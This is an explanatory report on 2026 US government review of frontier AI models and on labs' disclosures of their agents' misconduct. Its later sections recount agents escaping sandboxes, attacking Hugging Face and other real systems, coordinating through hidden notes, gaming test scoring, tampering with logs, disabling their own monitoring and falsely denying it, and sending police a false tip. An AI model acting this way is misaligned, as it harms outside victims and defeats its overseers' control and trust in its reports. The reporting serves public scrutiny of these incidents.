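The White House was already planning a more formal review process. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI and others on an executive order that would let intelligence agencies review models before release, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. Banks, chip companies and cloud providers also attended.

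At least while the executive order was being drafted, companies could bargain over its terms. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. President Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead" over China, Newsday reported. When he signed the order on 2 June, the limit was 30 days. Politico called this the industry's "latest victory", as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

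### What the June order provides

Trump's order applies to a "covered frontier model". The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the full text of the order, ties the term to "advanced cyber capabilities" but does not define it further. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials and using a classified set of tests. A company therefore has to ask the government whether its model counts, whereas under Biden's reporting duty it could compare the size of its training run with a published number.

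A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model itself, under rules meant to protect trade secrets and prevent insider theft. Biden had required only information, such as test results. The order does not call for the developer's own safety tests, but *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, warns participants to expect more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming.

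The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together, not from its public release. Suppose the fictional lab Halden plans to give a new model to power companies and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. If several organisations use powerful models to scan the same code, they will find many of the same flaws, and its maintainers may get more reports than they can handle. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real and decide which ones need patches first. Companies join voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury, which leads the work, had not specifically requested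 money for it in the 2027 budget.

| Due | Task | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Set up the vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury |
| 2 July | Issue orders to protect civilian federal networks; help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools | CISA |
| 1 August | Develop the classified tests and the threshold for a covered model | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| 1 August | Design the voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA |

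CAISI has no named role, although officials had to consult its parent agency, NIST. A Commerce spokesperson declined to explain the omission, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Officials point to a clause stating that nothing in "this section" authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite the order's section on frontier models as authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause does not affect other statutes, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. Commerce could therefore impose export controls on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text, although requiring a licence for a released model was hard to reconcile with its spirit.

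### Terms for military suppliers

On 5 June Trump issued a national security memorandum that set tougher terms for companies supplying AI to the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

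As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

The Council on Foreign Relations reads the clause against disabling systems as an answer to one question in the Anthropic dispute, which is who controls a system once the military has it. A commander has good reason to insist on that control. The clause applies less clearly to a model that refuses a task because of its training. Officials might treat the refusal as preventing use, much as the D.C. Circuit later decided that training Claude to refuse could count as manipulating it.

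The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, on which OpenAI's contract partly relies.

A lab can avoid these terms by not selling to national security agencies. A lab that does sell to them has to guess what counts as a "pattern of conduct", and whether declining an early review could be part of one. Similarly, TechTarget wrote that nobody knew whether review under the June order would be voluntary in practice for companies bidding for federal contracts.

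### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a version of this process in June, five weeks before the framework was due. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

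Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office. They wanted to test the model's security before more people had it. DW adds that officials were worried about foreign militaries and spy agencies using advanced models to find software flaws. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials, but Altman still had to discuss the model with Lutnick on 24 June, two days before the launch.

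OpenAI described the government's role differently to the public and to its staff. Its blog post, quoted by Fortune (2026), said it was starting with a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that their participation "has been shared with the government". In a memo to staff, obtained by The Information and reported by The Decoder, Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The blog post is accurate but incomplete, and someone who read only the post would think OpenAI chose its customers and told officials afterwards.

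OpenAI complied but objected openly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders, among others. Altman told staff that the process was "not our preferred long term model".

The export order against Anthropic was still in force for Fable 5 that week, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it released its own model against officials' wishes. But *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown, so fear was not its only reason to cooperate.

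The general release followed in early July. Altman called the process "very productive" on CNBC, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios. Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5 days earlier. The White House's denial may be legally correct, since no official had signed a licence for GPT-5.6, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, in which he described officials approving individual customers.

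Some of Trump's allies disliked the new approach. David Sacks wrote that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The article also mentions two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those findings were right, holding back GPT-5.6 would have delayed American defenders without denying much to attackers who could use a Chinese model. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear regulation but found it "hard to build when there's a moving target".

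### Gold Eagle and the customer lists

In July the dispute widened from one model to every list of early users. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration was dictating which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. The labs had previously chosen the members of their own programmes, Project Glasswing at Anthropic and Daybreak at OpenAI. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

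The new programme was called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) reported that, according to one of CNBC's sources, it would create a central government body with authority to decide which partners could join a model's launch. Constantin describes government approval as already required, whereas Quartz describes the administration as moving to take control, so it is unclear how much of the system was operating in July.

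CNBC's sources and the White House could both be right. A lab might be free to stay out of Gold Eagle but need officials' approval for every partner once it joined. The June order gave officials a role in choosing trusted partners in collaboration with developers, but gave neither side final authority. Anthropic had also been sending officials its proposed Glasswing members since the spring, and had seen the consequences of adding names without asking.

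A place on the list is valuable because it brings early access to powerful models. A bank with that access can find and fix holes in its own software before criminals can use the same models to look for them. In *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, The Information called membership of the trusted partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but reported that people outside the administration were confused about how it worked.

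### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the review framework by its 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that on 4 August the White House went over a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms.

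Fewer companies may have learned the details. Only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself, according to a person familiar with the briefing cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The companies at the White House agreed to the arrangement.

What outsiders know of the criteria comes mainly from such sources. Nolan reports these terms:

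- A covered model is closed (its developer keeps the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and should send a version close to the one they plan to launch.
- A mixed group of administration officials runs the review, with no single agency in charge.
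- Submitted models stay in high-security environments that keep detailed records of access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

Nolan takes the last phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict how a lab uses an unreleased model internally, a subject earlier proposals for AI oversight often neglected. But the phrase could also refer to government employees, in which case the restriction would be an ordinary precaution against theft.

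Open models fall outside the framework, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Their developers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". Companies working with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

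The exemption is odd from a security point of view. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. A voluntary American framework could have covered American developers of open models, though it could not have done much about DeepSeek or Alibaba.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Smaller and open-source companies had generally been left out of the discussions, according to Semafor's reporting in Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the two groups leading the campaign, had called the framework "the rulebook" for keeping tech companies from endangering the public, and argued that it could not work if only those companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of R Street,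 a free-market think tank, who usually wants less regulation than that group, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's.

Members of Congress had similar complaints. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, told Axios in July that there was "far too much confusion" about the vetting process. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight to a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy while companies offered ideas that would keep their federal contracts going.

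### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid has to contain realistic attacks, and publishing it would give those attacks to criminals. Publication could also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. If the government published a threshold, labs might train their models to score just below it. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned Axios that labs could "game" benchmarks to escape regulation.

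Foreign spies could also use a public list of trusted partners to work out which companies to attack if they wanted an unreleased model. The reported break-in to Mythos in April came through a supplier's systems, so this is a practical worry. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern that federal systems holding details of several labs' models would become a target.

These reasons apply to the test questions, the exact threshold, the partners' names and the location of the models. They don't explain why a small lab can't find out who decides whether its model is covered, how long the decision takes, what a trusted partner has to prove or how to challenge a refusal. Officials could publish all of that while keeping the tests classified. CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that officials had still not released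 the framework.

### How the public found out

The order, the memorandum, NIST's announcement and the companies' blog posts are public. The public learned much of what officials did with their powers because reporters saw Lutnick's three June letters to Anthropic and Altman's memo to staff, or because unnamed sources described Gold Eagle to CNBC.

A lab preparing a model in July could have learned more about the government's review process from Altman's memo than from anything the government had published. But anonymous accounts are a poor substitute for published rules. Reporters could not determine whether Gold Eagle was optional, which a company planning a launch needed to know.

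### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord on how the companies would police themselves. The companies publicly promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

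Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and prevent it from hacking other systems. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing them. The accord asks companies to check themselves and to pay outsiders to check them. The reported commitments do not include giving the government a model before release, so they do not replace the August framework.

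On 3 December the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed deadlines with the six companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which called the accord "nonbinding" and said the meeting "adds heft". By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

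Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic.

### Three tests of "voluntary"

An arrangement is meaningfully voluntary if a company can refuse, knows the rules before it decides, and suffers no penalty for refusing. Losing a benefit that comes only with participation, such as free testing, would not count as a penalty. The 2026 arrangements differ a good deal on these criteria.

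| Arrangement | Freedom to refuse | Known rules | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May testing agreements | Yes | Yes, to the labs that negotiated them | None reported |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Yes in law, doubtful in practice | No, the framework was unfinished | Export controls were a realistic risk |
| Approval of partner lists | Disputed | No published criteria | Unclear, but the same risk existed |
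| August review framework | Yes in law | Only to companies the White House briefed | Officials had mentioned export powers |
| September accord | Yes | Broadly, since Trump posted it | None announced |

No lab is known to have flatly refused a review, so the freedom to refuse is untested. Anthropic came closest in June, but the Fable 5 dispute concerned a model already on sale and a reported security flaw. It does not prove that a lab would face an export order for declining an early review. Still, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that his bureau had tools to use on companies outside the voluntary process, so a lab that refuses faces the threat of a penalty, even if he never imposes one.

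The law firm HSF Kramer also considers the framework voluntary on its face but sees "significant risk around nonparticipation" because the government can impose export controls at the last minute. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, likewise calls the June order "voluntary in form".

However, the testing itself is probably still voluntary for most labs. Labs had been giving the government early access since 2024, well before anyone threatened them with export law. The industry also got the review period cut by two-thirds before Trump signed the order. OpenAI criticised the process publicly and still released GPT-5.6 to everyone about two weeks after the preview began. Neither would have been likely under a strict licensing system.

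The government's control over release is much harder to describe as voluntary. OpenAI accepted limits it had not expected, with no written rules behind them, while its main rival's model was offline by government order. OpenAI could legally have launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June anyway, but it would have put its most valuable product at risk if Commerce had sent a second letter.

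## What happened when labs reported their own AI agents' misconduct?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports admitting that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers or misused their websites, mostly during tests. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Some victims learned what had happened only when the companies told them. California drew heavily on OpenAI's disclosures when it sued the company in November, but the suit was mainly about the harm its agents had done and the safety promises it had allegedly broken.

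Federal reviews before release would probably not have prevented the worst of these incidents, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the model family whose release officials had restricted in June, and the other was the prototype. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, as testers often do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are sealed environments with no direct internet access.

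The agents could still download software packages through an internal server. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the agents began leaving notes for one another there, first in files and later in folder names. On 8 July they started using a previously unknown flaw in the server to reach the internet, where they looked on Hugging Face for material related to their test. They used login credentials that people had accidentally left in public to upload datasets that made Hugging Face's machines reveal secrets and run commands. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines.

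OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to communicate and move around the network. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents' heavy activity then knocked the server offline, and on 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the server's developer. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

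OpenAI's first statement in July included none of this. The company later published all of it itself and acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Who found the attack

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own tests. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

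On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research network. OpenAI staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

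In that day's statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face. California later alleged that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The August report contradicts that but doesn't help OpenAI much, because it shows that well before the attack began, staff were dealing with agents that had escaped their limits.

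Hugging Face's response was friendly. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

### What the outside investigators added

Fortune reported in late July that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI for more details than its first account had given. By then, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its statement. On 26 August, OpenAI released its technical report and two outside groups released their own findings, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

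The outside groups were METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI, as they explain in the opening of their report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, beyond what they noted in the text. (How independent such investigators can be is a separate question.)

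*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's full report.

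OpenAI wrote in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. This is more worrying for officials because agents that study the scorer and interfere with logs are working against their supervisors, not just cheating on a test.

OpenAI did not mention the agents' messages to one another in its July statement or in the updates it added a week later, although its responders had shut down 311 message-board repositories on 20 July, the day before the statement came out. The company labelled its July findings preliminary, and it may not have grasped how much the messages mattered. But the public learned that hundreds of agents had coordinated, probably the most alarming part of the incident, about five weeks after OpenAI's staff began shutting that coordination down.

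### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened in its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July and had reached two of them by the time it published the report on 30 July. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

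Claude had been trying to win hacking exercises, and Anthropic had told it that they were a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, Claude did have internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one, then stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

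Anthropic argued that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. This seems fair for the research model, but it is a weaker defence of Opus 4.7, which carried on in all four runs after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

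The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found it in August in a set of overlooked transcripts, while gathering records for METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar accident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic later explained in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time.

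### The autumn reports

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

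On 20 October, OpenAI also disclosed two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitor them. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

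Anthropic published its own list of lesser incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency, and that the real-world impact was minimal.

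The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Although it had no information about the murder, it used the tip form to send the police a message that began "I may have information regarding this case." Anthropic had forbidden it to create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

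The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators, but they still objected strongly, saying that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They also criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

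### How long the companies took

The dates below are all from 2026 and come from the companies' reports and news accounts. "Unknown" means that these sources do not establish a date.

| Incident | Happened | Company detected it | Those affected told | Government told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | Unknown | 21 July |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not reached by 30 July) | Unknown | 30 July |
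| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | Unknown | 9 September |
| UK institute: Mythos 5 tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The institute is a government body | 4 August |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | Unknown | September | September (Australia) | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Unknown | About two months later | White House, by 9 October | 9 October |
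| OpenAI: weakened monitoring | Unknown | Unknown | No outside victim reported | Unknown | 20 October |

Where only the month is known, the delay appears as a range. For Anthropic's first three break-ins, the figures apply to the earliest incident.

| Incident | From event to detection | From event to notifying those affected | From event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8 days | 9 days | 10 days |
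| Anthropic: first three break-ins | 85–114 days | 88–117 days | 91–120 days |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | 182–242 days | 182–251 days | 221–251 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Unknown | 63–121 days | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia tip | Unknown | About two months | 83 days |

In the first two cases, nearly all the delay came before the company knew what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face a day after its alert, and Anthropic contacted its victims within three days of finding the incidents. The Hugging Face figures depend on treating 19 July as the date of detection. OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet without permission in late May, nearly eight weeks before the company told Hugging Face anything.

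It is impossible to say whether the companies were slow to notice the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents or slow to report them. The difference matters for judging their candour, because a company that reports a problem the day it finds it may have poor monitoring but is not hiding anything.

### What officials did with the reports

The White House responded to Anthropic's October report the day it came out. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) directly linked the administration's new reporting requirement to the incidents involving government systems. The White House also told AI firms to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure clearly prompted the requirement, but it is hard to call this a punishment for coming forward, since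 the requirement applied to the whole industry.

In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began in the summer, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

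The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company has told customers it tests its models securely, its later report of an escape may help prove that claim false. The commission's interest in safety incidents suggests it was using the companies' reports, but the news accounts do not show that a report prompted the inquiry, which could have begun before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

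California's use of the disclosures is much easier to trace. Attorney General Rob Bonta was investigating the Hugging Face attack by early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story. Bonta had a particular reason to be interested because he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, after the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments.

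Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. He alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing and close monitoring while running models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a phrase Huo (2026) also quotes in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

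Much of the evidence in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* matches what OpenAI or its invited investigators had already revealed:

- Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack, which the company had described in its August report.
- He gives the numbers of agents on the message board and in the attack that METR had published, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.
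- He cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring, and a company research paper finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, as Boone reports.
- He writes that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, he had few other sources for what happened inside the company. The main independent evidence is Hugging Face's account of the attack and OpenAI's earlier public promises.

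OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports as proof of a "transparent effort" to fix it and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Congress has done less, apart from lawmakers' complaints in August about "ad-hoc" oversight. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress that takes office in January to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI.

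### Did officials punish candour?

The evidence that labs were worse off for reporting misconduct is strongest for Anthropic. It found the July break-ins by its agents only because it searched its records, and the victims it reached had noticed nothing. The Philadelphia police had received a piece of spam and would probably never have discovered who sent it. A company that had not searched would have had no such incidents to report, and might have avoided the criticism in October. The FTC also confirmed that it had subpoenaed two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had published detailed accounts of their agents' misconduct.

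OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had broken into real organisations, and both have their headquarters in San Francisco, but Bonta sued only OpenAI. Large numbers of OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown flaws to attack a major platform, whereas Claude had got in through an open connection and used basic techniques. The scale of the harm explains Bonta's choice better than the amount each company published, although his 2025 agreement with OpenAI may also have played a part.

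Staying silent would probably not have protected OpenAI either. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI understood its own role, and had already found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. By the time OpenAI came forward, it could do little to stop people from finding out, and could mainly influence how much detail they got.

In a newsletter quoted by The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of disregarding red flags and putting growth ahead of safety. In the complaint, he also accuses it of withholding information about other incidents. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October and told Bonta about more than 80 losses of control. The two counts may use different definitions, but if they cover the same kind of event, OpenAI had made fewer than a quarter of them public, and part of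 the state's grievance is that it disclosed too little.

The complaints about late notice are reasonable but harder to assess. Australia's government could not protect a health portal without knowing that an agent had breached it, and Anthropic's false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Officials were right to blame the companies for concealment if they detected these incidents promptly and then waited weeks to tell anyone. But if the companies detected them only in September, their monitoring was at fault, and officials learned of that failure from the companies' own reports.

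## Are the people who test the models independent?

Officials learned much of what they knew about the agent incidents from the companies responsible. Outside testers can check such accounts, but in late 2026 none of the main ones was fully independent. The government's testing centre was moving closer to the White House, and private evaluators worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' permission. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is not part of an American company or the Trump administration, but it also depends on labs choosing to share their models, and in September the White House asked the labs to wait before doing so.

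### What labs and the public want from a tester

In 2025 the Commerce Department's centre, then called CAISI, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its demonstration attack got past the protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). British testers were also attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, using tools unavailable to the public.

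OpenAI had little to fear from the testers, who understood what they had found and reported it to the people who could fix it. In June 2026, by contrast, news of a bypass went from Amazon to cabinet members, and sources told Axios that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take two models down. A lab will more readily show an unfinished or embarrassing result to specialists who can judge how serious it is and will keep it confidential.

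Testers also need good security to keep labs' information confidential, because holding several labs' secrets makes them a target for attackers. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives this material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. The public then has to rely on the evaluator's judgement, which is less trustworthy if an unwelcome finding could lead the evaluator to lose its access or its staff to lose their jobs. A company would usually prefer a tester to play down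 a risk. A government might want that too, to help an industry it favours, or it might want the risk exaggerated to justify action against a company it distrusts.

### CAISSI moves towards the White House

By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two former government officials who said CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

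In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

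The centre was in a weak position to resist. Its director lost the job in April within days of starting, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was filling in as director. The Associated Press put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Axios had earlier reported $15 million. By comparison, METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months.

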